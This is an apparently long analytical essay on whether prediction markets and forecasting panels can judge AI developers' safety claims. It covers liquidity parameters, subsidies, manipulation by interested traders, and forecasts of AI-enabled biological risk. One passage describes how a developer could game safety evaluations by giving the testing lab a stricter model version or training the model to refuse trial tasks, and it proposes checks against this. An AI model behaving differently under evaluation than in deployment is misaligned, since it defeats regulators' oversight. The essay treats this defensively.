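Trading on the large exchanges is heavily concentrated in a small share of markets and accounts. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) examined 802,863 settled Polymarket markets created between January 2023 and May 2026. The average market had $84,404 of trading over its lifetime, but the median had only $3,542, and nearly a third never reached $1,000. The top 1% of markets took 62.4% of the money. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) found that 1% of accounts did 79.2% of Polymarket's trading by value. Some of the volume may not be real. *Measuring Trade Direction* cites an estimate that about a quarter of it looks like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

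AI is a small topic on these exchanges. In a 2026 essay in Asterisk, Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current internal prediction market, sorted Polymarket and Kalshi markets by usefulness. He found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million of trading on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. By comparison, he counted $3.8 billion in markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median of $82,000 per market. Which laboratory leads is also a very different question from whether a model's safeguards work.

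A market on a safety claim would probably fare more like Kalshi's early markets on Covid, which Schwarz describes as what experts had asked for. They averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they did. Play money attracts more people to obscure questions. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, and those that had settled by July 2024 had drawn 47 traders on average.

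#### Does volume make prices more accurate?

Evidence on whether markets with more trading are more accurate is mixed. Schwarz found that higher volume went with better accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, about a quarter of his sample, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Safety claims take months or years to settle, so their markets fall in the longer group, where thin trading seems to hurt accuracy.

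Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, studied the 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets that had usable prices a week before the end. At that point, prices were within 25 percentage points of the outcome in 89% of the quarter of markets that attracted the most attention, compared with 71% of the rest. But 19 popular markets that missed by more than that held 22% of the money, mostly because of the 2024 presidential election. A week before Iran's supreme leader lost power, another market was also badly wrong, giving him a 1.9% chance of losing it by a certain date. These are all large markets, so the figures are weak evidence about one with $3,000 of trading.

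Other studies find no benefit from volume. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found no significant link between the number of trades and accuracy in a regression on 1,019 markets. Markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices were more accurate, perhaps because specialists dominated them. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study of the 2024 American elections in which PredictIt, a small exchange that had historically capped stakes at $850, was more accurate than Kalshi or Polymarket. The exchanges may have asked questions of different difficulty, which would make the comparison unfair. Still, a sponsor should probably try to attract the few people who know something about the claim and not worry much about total volume.

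### Paying for a market maker

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Ana and Ben used, lets those few people trade without waiting for a partner. It can also work as a price list for one-dollar shares in "fails" and "holds". If the program has sold f shares in "fails" and h in "holds", its cost function is

C(f, h) = b ln(e^(f/b) + e^(h/b)).

A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of the next small fraction of a "fails" share is

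e^(f/b) / (e^(f/b) + e^(h/b)),

and the two prices always add up to one dollar. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter, in dollars. A larger b means that traders must buy more shares to move the price by the same amount. The number of shares needed is b times the change in log-odds.

If f and h both start at zero, the market opens at 50%. To open at 5% with b = 1,000, the program starts as though it had already sold 2,944 "holds" shares. The sponsor's loss at the end is

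b × ln(closing price of the true outcome / opening price of that outcome).

It is largest when traders have become certain of the right answer. With b = 1,000, the maximum losses are:

| Opening price of "fails" | If the claim fails | If the claim holds | Average, if 5% of such claims fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $693 | $693 | $693 |
| 5% | $2,996 | $51 | $199 |

Opening at 5% exposes the sponsor to a bigger loss in the rare bad case but costs much less on average than opening at 50%. At 50%, the first trader can move the price to 5% and expect to earn $495 without giving the sponsor any new information. Hanson therefore advises sponsors to open at their own estimate. The sponsor of a conditional market pays nothing after a rejection, so a 60% chance of acceptance cuts the average cost of opening at 5% from $199 to $119.

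The program always offers a trade, but that doesn't make the trade worth the wait. With b = 1,000, a trader who moves the price from 8% to 5% buys 502 "holds" shares for $470. If acceptance is certain, she expects to gain $7, or 1.5%, which is less than the earlier 3.3% because the price moves against her as she buys. Doubling b would double both her stake and her expected gain, so the return would still be 1.5%. A bigger subsidy of this kind therefore can't get her to correct the price if her money would earn more in the bank over the same period.

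A bigger subsidy does help pay for research. The forecaster in an earlier example could spend a day finding out whether the chance of failure was 1% or 9%, and with b = 1,000 she would expect to earn about $12. If her day costs $1,000, b has to be about 86,500. When she is the only trader, the sponsor also expects to pay $1,000, which is a fair price for the research. But if she moves the price from 5% to 9% and the accepted claim then fails, the sponsor owes her about $51,000. To cover every possible sequence of trades, the sponsor needs $259,000 in reserve.

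#### What b does when three people trade

That calculation assumed a trader who doesn't mind risk. Most people do, and Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, work out where the price ends up if traders with a standard form of risk aversion keep trading until nobody wants to continue:

closing log-odds = (b × opening log-odds + sum of t × each trader's log-odds) / (b + sum of t).

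Here t is a trader's risk tolerance in dollars, roughly the largest amount she would flip a coin to win if she stood to lose half that amount. The closing price is a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the opening price, which has weight b.

Suppose the market opens at 5% and three evaluators have found signs of a weakness. They put the chance of failure at 10%, 20% and 36%, which average to 20% in log-odds. Each has a risk tolerance of $1,000 and sticks to her own estimate whatever the others do.

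| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Price if they trade until they stop | Price after one trade each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | 19% | 11% to 34% |
| 1,000 | $3,000 | 14% | 13% to 22% |
| 3,000 | $9,000 | 10% | 11% to 12% |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | 7% | 7% |

With b at 100, the price can get close to 20% only if the evaluators come back and trade repeatedly. If each trades once, the price mostly reflects whoever traded last. With b at 10,000, the order of trades hardly matters, but the evaluators can't afford to move the price far, and a regulator who saw 7% would miss their warning. The sponsor would also be risking a hundred times as much money as with b at 100, for a worse forecast. The final price also depends on the opening price. If the market with b = 1,000 opened at 50%, it would settle at 26%.

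*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) proves that this trade-off is general. The paper calls the pull of the opening price market-maker bias, which grows with b, and the error from stopping too early convergence error, which shrinks as b grows. The third part, sampling error, comes from the traders' own mistakes and falls only as more people trade. The paper recommends setting b in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend. In its simulations, a large b works better when the market closes after a few trades, and a small b works better when it runs for longer. For these three evaluators, a b near 1,000 looks like a reasonable compromise.

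Real traders would learn from one another's trades, which should reduce both errors. But with b at 86,500, enough to pay for a day's research, these three evaluators could move the price only from 5% to 5.3%. If the sponsor wants people to investigate and then trade on what they find, it has to increase both the subsidy and the amount they can stake.

Traders with small budgets can raise the price of failure more easily than they can lower it. With b = 1,000, moving the price from 5% to 20% puts $172 at risk, while moving it back down puts $1,386 at risk. This difference also affects how much it costs to manipulate the price. Fortnow and Sami show that in a two-outcome market, a trader who runs out of money still moves the price straight toward her belief, as far as her budget allows. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no market scoring rule satisfying some mild conditions can guarantee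 this. This is a reason to prefer the two-way conditional market over one that lists "accepted and fails", "accepted and holds" and "rejected".

### Ways to spend the subsidy

#### A few well-funded markets

Fradkin and colleagues want AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to pay for markets on AI's effects. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they suggest contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and on whether AI systems will reach certain abilities. They argue that such markets don't exist because traders avoid thin markets, where they can't get in or out without moving the price, and their absence keeps the markets thin.

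A sponsor could get trading started by offering to both buy and sell, but it might lose money on the positions it takes. Fradkin and colleagues prefer sponsorship, in which the sponsor pays other people to post offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, as Polymarket already allows. They don't know how much sponsorship would be enough and would like to run experiments to find out.

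Their proposal suits the labor market better than safety claims. They set four tests for a good contract: anyone can check the outcome, the data will keep appearing in the same form, no trader can easily change the result, and enough people care. Official employment figures easily pass the first three. A claim about one model may fail the second, because they reject anything that depends on a single company's voluntary disclosure, and it will usually fail the fourth. A sponsor who can fund only a few markets should therefore choose claims about widely used models that an independent laboratory is already committed to testing.

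#### Pooling similar claims

A sponsor could instead create one contract on a group of claims. Suppose the agency is reviewing 20 claims about safeguards against misuse, and the contract pays the share of accepted claims that fail. Traders would get a refund only if the agency rejected all 20, which is almost impossible if each claim has an independent 60% chance of acceptance. More people will have an opinion about the industry's safeguards than about one model's. The price would be enough for a regulator judging its reviewers, or for an insurer covering all the models at one premium, but it would not show which claims were weak.

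Hanson's rule can also cover every combination of outcomes in one market, so that news about a shared safeguard changes the forecasts for all the claims that depend on it. He proves that, for the same b, combining the markets does not increase the sponsor's maximum expected loss. For 20 separate claims opened at 5% with b = 1,000, that maximum is $3,970 if the agency accepts all of them. If all 20 depend on one safeguard and would hold or fail together, the maximum for the combined market is $199. Updating so many linked prices can take a lot of computing.

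Hanson's *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013) describes an earlier market of this kind, DAGGRE, which IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, funded from 2011 to 2013. It covered about 100 claims about foreign events at a time and had about 300 users a month. That is three users per claim, about what a safety market could expect. DAGGRE paid its users a total of $3,000 a month, none of which depended on performance.

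#### Paying interest

Paying interest on stakes addresses the problem of the trader who left the price at 8%. If the sponsor pays her the same 4% a year as the bank, including on refunded trades, she can expect to gain 3.3% or 2.0% on top of that interest. This would cost about $4,100 on $50,000 of stakes held for two years. The sponsor should pay interest only on a trader's net position. Otherwise, people could buy equal numbers of "fails" and "holds" shares and collect interest without adding any information to the forecast. Interest would not compensate a trader for a day spent reading test reports before trading.

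#### Money that staff must trade with

Abaluck suggests that laboratories give employees seed money that they must use in an internal market. He credits the idea to Fradkin and colleagues, although in their post they ask laboratories to sponsor markets and don't mention trading by employees. Employees know the most about the safeguards, and they have no better use for money they can't withdraw. If the scheme raised each evaluator's risk tolerance from $1,000 to $10,000, the market with b = 1,000 would settle at 19% instead of 14%. Employees who know little would also have to trade, so better-informed employees would have someone to win money from.

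However, employees often gain when their company releases a model, and they may not want their managers to see them betting against it. Schwarz adds that the internal markets at companies such as Google and Microsoft were all small.

#### Using a panel instead

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested markets with three traders, all students. Each student saw a few private coin flips, and the group had to forecast the next result. This was one flip with two possible outcomes in the simple version, and three related flips with eight possible outcomes in the complex version. The researchers measured how far the group's final forecast was from the one that all the private evidence together would support.

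| Method | Average error, simple | Average error, complex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The poll used the Delphi method over five rounds. Everyone's pay depended on the group's final average, so nobody gained by misleading the others. In the complex version, the poll beat the ordinary market (p < 0.001), but its lead over the scoring rule could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The evidence that the scoring rule did poorly in the simple version is only suggestive (p about 0.1). Healy and colleagues noticed that one bad trader could ruin a scoring-rule market's forecast, whereas averaging reduced the effect of her mistake in the poll. The evaluators' market with b = 100 has the same weakness as the scoring-rule market, because the last trade decides the price.

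The participants were students forecasting coin flips for about $35, not experts judging a real system. But the groups were about the size that a safety claim would attract, and the replication study also found that a simple survey did nearly as well as its market. If only a handful of people understand a claim, a sponsor should probably pay them for their time as a panel, and also score their forecasts if the outcome will ever be known. Five evaluators at $2,000 each would cost $10,000, and the sponsor would not need a large reserve.

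A panel can't hear from someone the sponsor didn't think to invite. Once the panel has finished, the sponsor could let other people contribute by opening a small market with the panel's forecast as the starting price. With b = 1,000 and an opening price of 5%, an engineer who knows of a flaw that the panel missed could raise the price to 20% by risking $172. She would earn $1,386 if the agency accepted the claim and it failed. The sponsor could never lose more than $3,000.

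## Traders who gain from acceptance

A small market that is open to an engineer with a warning is also open to people who care about the decision itself. The developer earns money from a release, its investors expect their shares to rise, and its staff may get bonuses that depend on the launch. A rival would like the agency to reject the claim, and so would a campaigner who thinks nobody should release such models. All of them have an outside incentive, which is a gain from the decision apart from any payment for the forecast. Unlike the traders in earlier examples, who misreport only because of how the market pays them, a trader with an outside incentive may be willing to lose money in the market.

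### What influence costs

Suppose the true chance that a claim will fail is 20%, the market says so, and the sponsor has set the market maker's liquidity parameter b at $1,000. The developer moves the forecast to 5%. If the agency accepts the claim, the developer expects to lose

b × [0.2 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.95)] = 0.14b,

or about $140. It loses $1,386 if the claim fails and gains $172 if it holds. A launch may be worth millions.

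Raising b is an impractical defense. The sponsor would need a b of about 7.2 million to make this move cost the developer $1 million, and could then lose $21 million if it had opened the market at 5%.

The developer doesn't even have to go as far as 5%. If the agency accepts any claim with a forecast below 10%, 9.9% is enough. A rival who wants to block a sound claim needs to raise the forecast only to 10.1%. With b at $1,000, the two moves compare as follows:

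| | Developer hides a weakness | Rival blocks a sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of failure | 20% | 5% |
| Forecast after the trade | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Money the trader must put down | $703 | $55 |
| Expected loss if the agency accepts | $46 | $17 |
| Loss if the agency rejects | $0 | $0 |

The last row follows from refunding trades when the claim is rejected. In an ordinary market, trying to manipulate the price costs money whether or not it changes anyone's decision. In a market conditional on acceptance, the developer pays for its manipulation only if the claim is accepted, and a rival who gets the claim rejected pays nothing.

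### When other traders push back

After the developer has moved the forecast from 20% to 5%, a trader who believes 20% can profit by moving it back. If the agency accepts the claim, she expects to earn the $140 that the developer expects to lose. She needs much less cash, because she risks $172 each time and the developer risks $1,386. Three evaluators with $1,000 each could undo 17 such moves, which would require about $24,000 from the developer. That would discourage a hobbyist, but probably not a company with a product to launch.

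When acceptance depends on the price, refunds again discourage traders from fully correcting it. An evaluator expects to earn $94 by moving the price back only to 9.9%, which is still low enough for the acceptance the developer wants, and nothing by moving it all the way back to 20%.

Pushing back against the rival is more profitable. A trader who moves the forecast back from 10.1% to 5% gets the claim accepted and expects to earn $17. But she has to do it before trading closes, and the rival can wait until the last minute to trade.

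In a more optimistic model, from *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), a manipulator wants the price to reach a target that other traders can't be sure of. The average target has no effect on the price, presumably because the other traders allow for it. More uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate, because it raises the profits from informed trading and so gives more people a reason to become informed. For a safety claim, the problem is the cost of becoming informed. If finding a flaw in the claim takes a day's work at $1,000, nobody will look for it to make an expected profit of $140.

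### A stake that everybody knows about

Traders can sometimes learn from another trader's bets if they understand that trader's motives. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analyze a market with the logarithmic rule and two traders. The first has private information and an outside payoff that rises with the final price. The second, who trades last, has his own information and no outside payoff. Both know exactly how large the first trader's outside payoff is.

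In the safety version, the developer trades first and an independent evaluator trades second. The developer knows whether the chance of failure is 5% or 20%. If the evaluator believed whatever the developer forecast, a developer who knew the chance was 20% could forecast 5% at an expected cost of $140. When being believed is worth less than $140 to the developer, it can do no better than tell the truth, so the evaluator can trust its forecast. When being believed is worth more, the evaluator can't rely on a forecast of 5%.

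A developer with good news can then exaggerate to prove it. If being believed is worth $300, it forecasts just under 2%. The exaggeration costs it about $17 on average, but would cost a developer with bad news $300, cancelling the gain from being believed. The evaluator can therefore conclude that the news is good and move the forecast back up to the level the combined evidence supports. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to a well-known model of the job market, in which able workers get an expensive education to distinguish themselves from less able ones.

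With realistic stakes, such as $1 million for being believed and a b of $1,000, the developer would have to forecast an absurdly small probability of failure, with more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. It would owe about $5 million if the agency accepted the claim and the claim then failed. A developer who believed the probability of failure was 20% would expect to lose $1 million this way, and one who believed it was 5% would expect to lose $250,000. In effect, the developer would be posting a $5 million bond, and a sponsor who likes that idea should ask for the bond directly.

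The signal works only if a developer with good news is willing to exaggerate at least as far as one with bad news. The developer with good news may be less willing, because it has little to gain from being believed if the evaluator's own evidence would usually get a sound claim accepted anyway. Even when the signal can work, there are other equilibria in which the developer may make the same forecast whatever it knows.

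The result also requires the other traders to know who has a stake, how much it is worth and which trade came from that person. If they are unsure whether the first trader has a stake, and the possible stake is large enough, no equilibrium brings all the information into the price. Traders are usually unsure of this in a market with anonymous accounts.

### Paying to cancel a stake

A sponsor who consults one expert can try to offset the expert's interest in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a forecaster about the weekend's weather before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, so she has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier proves that the mayor can make her honest only by paying her a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision.

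Suppose a safety engineer at the developer will get a $50,000 bonus if the agency accepts the claim. The agency pays her for accuracy and deducts $50,000 if it accepts. The decision no longer affects her total earnings, so the bonus gives her no reason to lie. But she would refuse to take part. To get her cooperation, the agency could instead pay her $50,000 if it rejects the claim, which has the same effect on her incentives.

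That might be affordable for one engineer. For a developer that stands to make $5 million from a launch, the agency would have to pay $5 million every time it rejected a claim, and developers would soon submit bad claims to collect the money. Boutilier suggests choosing experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests match the decision maker's, or who cannot decline to forecast.

The agency also has to know the size of the stake. If it knows only that the bonus is between $45,000 and $55,000, and always deducts a fixed amount such as the midpoint, the engineer can gain at most $10,000 by misreporting. To be sure that her report stays within five percentage points of her belief despite this incentive, the agency would have to pay $4 million per unit of Brier score. An honest 5% forecast would then cost her $3.6 million if the claim failed.

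Boutilier also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, so the laboratory would have to test rejected models too. The engineer doesn't have to know the agency's threshold in advance, but she must be able to check afterward what the agency decided. If the agency uses an ordinary score, keeping its threshold secret reduces her incentive to lie, because she can't tell which lie will work, but doesn't remove it.

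### What happened in experiments

Laboratory markets have often resisted manipulation. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, traders with different information bought and sold an asset, and half of them earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Those traders tried to push prices up. According to Chen, Gao and colleagues, the other traders responded by accepting lower prices, and the market was as accurate as before. Everyone knew that some traders would try to raise prices, but not which ones.

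The manipulators in that experiment bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred to let the others pay to move the price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed both obstacles. Eight traders each received a private clue, correct two times in three, about which of two events would happen. Observers watched the market and invested according to their own forecasts. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined the traders with four times the money of any other trader, or a third of all the cash in the market. The manipulator knew which event would happen and earned money only when the observers backed the wrong one.

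This manipulation succeeded. In two sets of 20 rounds without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 and 0.59 with the price that all the clues together would justify. In the manipulation treatment, the correlation was 0.02. The evidence comes from only one group of traders per treatment, and the design deliberately favored the manipulator. But a developer would also care more about acceptance than about its trading losses. It would need $1,500 to have a third of the money in a market with three evaluators who have $1,000 each.

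Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for the amount of money that manipulation requires. They simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one large trader who always overvalued one outcome. With their settings, the large trader needed about 40% of the market's capital to distort the price meaningfully. They also derived a simple approximation:

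price error = large trader's share of capital × error in its valuation.

If the evaluators put the chance of failure at 20% and the developer trades as though it were zero, the developer needs just over half of the market's capital to bring the price below 10%. In the evaluators' market that is a little over $3,000, whereas in an election market it would be a great deal of money.

Each simulated trader also received a fresh, unbiased signal of the truth at every step, so their trades kept moving the price back toward the truth. Smart and colleagues found that distortions lasted longer when ordinary traders were slow to learn, and that the price could oscillate when those traders copied it heavily. Evaluators judging a model's safeguards, by contrast, may see no new evidence for months, and any they do see may come from the developer.

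Real markets with few traders recover slowly from manipulation. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* reports an experiment on Manifold in which researchers placed random bets that moved prices up or down by five percentage points, and left a control group of markets alone. Prices drifted back fastest during the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another site were harder to move. A smaller follow-up using currency redeemable for dollars gave similar results. The five-point shifts may have lasted because they looked plausible. In a safety market, a shift of that size could easily move a claim from 12% to 7%, across the agency's threshold.

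#### Conditional markets in the laboratory

None of these markets canceled trades based on a decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested such cancellation separately, using traders who didn't care about the decision itself. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. A computer acted as the decision maker, with the goal of drawing a black ball. Traders knew the contents of both urns and traded in a separate market for each. The market for any urn the computer didn't draw from was void.

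In the first experiment, 398 people recruited online each traded alone against an automated market maker for eight rounds. They all had to pass a test on the rules, which nearly half of the candidates failed. On average, the most profitable manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty. The researchers compared four decision rules:

| Decision rule | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision maker drew from the worse urn |
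|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 17.4% | Not applicable |
| Choose at random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Lottery favoring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always choose the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Traders manipulated prices under the two rules that used them, but only slightly. In rounds where lying was profitable, the pricing errors in the two markets totaled about 33 points when the decision maker drew from both urns, and about 6 points more under either price-based rule. The lottery didn't make traders more honest, and it led to many more bad decisions. But the experiment apparently didn't divide payments by the chance of each decision, so it didn't fairly test the payments that are supposed to make a lottery work.

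The second experiment paired 186 people, so each had a live opponent. Always choosing the higher price now produced no more error than choosing at random, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation. But the estimated effect on error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, which doesn't rule out an increase as large as the 6 points in the first experiment.

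Relying on this result would also be wrong when traders have a stake in the decision. The participants earned about $2.50 for 15 minutes' work, and the researchers deliberately excluded outside incentives. They cite a 2013 experiment that two of them ran, in which experts did have a stake in the decision, and describe it as evidence of manipulation. Both traders here also knew exactly what was in the urns, whereas in a safety market the developer's opponent may know less than the developer.

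### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also bet on an outcome and then bring it about. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found this on Polymarket. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. The contract settled on the price at a single instant. Large Bitcoin orders immediately began arriving on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that the buyers and sellers were not acting on news.

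The team classified about 1,600 periods as manipulated because of their unusually large late orders. Just before the close, the market gave some bets at least a 90% chance of winning. These bets lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time when a large late order ran against them. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods. The researchers picked out those accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky.

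In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon used the average over the last 60 seconds. An order that moves the price for only ten of those seconds moves the average by a sixth as much. The accounts that the same method identified in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during those days, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

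The developer of an AI model has more control over the evidence of failure than these traders had over Bitcoin. It could send the laboratory a version with stricter safeguards than the one customers use, or train the model to refuse the specific tasks in the trial. If the question depends on public reports of failures, the developer could withhold its records until the deadline has passed.

This kind of manipulation needs no trading. If a claim has a 20% chance of being false and the developer can keep three quarters of such failures out of the official result, honest traders will forecast 5%, just as they would if nobody had discovered those failures. Nobody will correct the price, because anyone who raised it to 20% would expect to lose money. The scored panel will also forecast 5% if the sponsor scores it on the same result.

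The sponsor can make the evidence harder to control. The laboratory should choose the test tasks only after the developer has deposited the model. Three laboratories could run separate trials and decide the outcome by majority, so influencing one would matter only when the other two disagreed. Random checks on the released model would show whether customers are getting the version the laboratories tested.

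Critics and rivals can influence the outcome too. Someone who has bought "fails" could pay people to break the safeguards and publish the method. If the question is settled by whether harm occurs, she could profit from causing it. A small market limits the temptation, because the sponsor in the example can lose at most about $3,000. A large commercial market, where traders can also win money from one another, would offer much larger gains.

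### Who is allowed to trade

American law requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, reaffirmed this standard for event contracts in a 2026 advisory. A contract that settles on a developer's own disclosures would have trouble meeting the standard. But the standard concerns which contracts an exchange may list, so a sponsor still needs its own rule on whether the developer's employees may trade.

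Banning all employees from trading would exclude the people who know the most about the safeguards, but letting all of them trade would allow those who can delay a test or alter a model to bet on the result. A reasonable compromise is to exclude anyone who can affect the decision or the trial, and let other employees bet only that the claim will fail, up to a small limit. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch has no reason outside the market to exaggerate the risk, so her bet against the claim is informative. She might still stay silent to protect her bonus, and her employment contract may forbid her to trade on confidential information.

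The same one-sided rule could restrict rivals to buying "holds". They would rarely want to, which is a good reason not to mind losing their trades.

### Checks a sponsor can run

Position limits are the obvious protection, and Smart and colleagues favor them where an exchange can enforce them. The sponsor should limit shares rather than cash, because the same amount of cash can raise a low forecast much further than it can lower one. With b at $1,000, a trader with $500 can lower a forecast of 20% only to 12%, but can raise a forecast of 5% to 42%. With a limit of 700 shares, a trader could lower the first forecast only to 11% and raise the second only to 9.6%, so could not push either across a 10% threshold alone.

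An honest engineer who found a serious flaw in a claim with a 5% forecast couldn't get the agency to reject it on her own either. A second trader would have to agree with her first. That seems fair, but only if the sponsor verifies who owns each account and applies one limit to the developer, its managers and its investors together.

Traders should also disclose their employer and any stake in the decision. The sponsor can then recalculate the price without the trades of people who have a stake. Under the logarithmic rule, buying 1,000 "holds" shares lowers the log-odds of failure by 1,000/b. If the market closes at a 9% chance of failure, and accounts linked to the developer hold 1,000 such shares, removing those shares raises it to 21%. The price might not have been 21% if those accounts had never traded, since other traders may have reacted to them, but a gap this large between the closing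 and recalculated prices would justify delaying the decision.

The timing of trades is also worth checking. The American Civics Exchange, which gave cash prizes for trading on political outcomes, found that traders were moving prices just before its monthly deadline, when nobody had time to respond. According to Teschner and colleagues, the exchange switched to a random closing time on the final day. Deck and colleagues found that traders' outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative even when a manipulator had distorted the prices of completed trades. Markets that use only an automated market maker have no such offers to inspect.

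The best comparison is with forecasts from people who have no stake and can't see the market price. The sponsor could ask a paid panel of independent evaluators for forecasts before the market opens and again just before it closes. The survey and the market agreed closely in the replication study, so a large gap would be unusual. If the panel's forecast is 18% and the market's is 6%, the agency should ask both sides for their evidence before it decides. The gap alone doesn't prove manipulation, because the traders may know something the panel doesn't.

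The panel is useful even if nobody tries to cheat. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers in an experiment underused the information in prices when the market contained manipulators. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies even when there was no manipulator. A reviewer who distrusts an accurate 20% forecast may accept a claim she should have rejected. A second forecast from people with nothing to gain gives her a reason to take the first one seriously.

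## Choosing forecasters, human and AI

A sponsor assembling a panel of independent evaluators can choose from subject experts, generalists with strong forecasting records, and AI systems. No study seems to have compared all three at forecasting whether accepted safety claims would later fail. The closest evidence comes from forecasts about AI and epidemic risk, which many safety claims also address.

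### Expert forecasts of biological risk

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the largest study of this kind. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

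The participants then gave new forecasts for 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert thought the risk would then be 1.5%, and the generalists gave similar answers.

In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. That figure assumes both measures, but a developer citing it to support a safety claim based on safeguards would control only the first.

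Nobody has scored these conditional forecasts because 2028 is still ahead, and some of the conditions may never occur. Even after 2028, the outcome will probably reveal little about who was right, because a year without such an epidemic has a 98.5% chance if the risk is 1.5% and a 99.7% chance if it is 0.3%.

One condition, that an AI system matches the virologists, had already come true when the institute published the study. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. A forecaster can coherently give 0.3% overall and 1.5% under the condition only if she thinks the condition has at most a 20% chance, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once she learned of o3's result, she should have raised her overall forecast to about 1.5%, unless other news gave her reason not to.

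### A trial with a surprising result

A later survey found no such rise. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their question about 2028 was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, yet the median answer was again 0.3%. The respondents may not have known about o3, or may have thought the test mattered less than the earlier experts did.

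The survey was about a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial closely resembled the one in the invented example. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and minimal instructions for three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

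| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Actual share completing all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. But chance in a small trial doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been under 1%.

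The superforecasters came closer than the virologists, with the biosecurity experts in between. The groups were small, and the differences between their median forecasts were not statistically significant (p = 0.239 for superforecasters against all the experts on success with AI). A ranking over 12 questions gives somewhat stronger evidence. Ten of the 15 most accurate people were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the groups had been equally skilled, the chance of ten or more superforecasters in the top 15 would have been only about 2%.

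A safety claim about novices usually concerns the difference that AI makes, and the virologists forecast that difference almost as well as the superforecasters did. The virologists' median forecasts for the two groups of novices are 10 points apart, and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart. The virologists badly overestimated what novices could do in both groups, but much of that error cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. This comparison is rough because the gap between two medians isn't the same as the median forecast of the gap. If a claim depends on the difference, the sponsor should ask forecasters for it directly.

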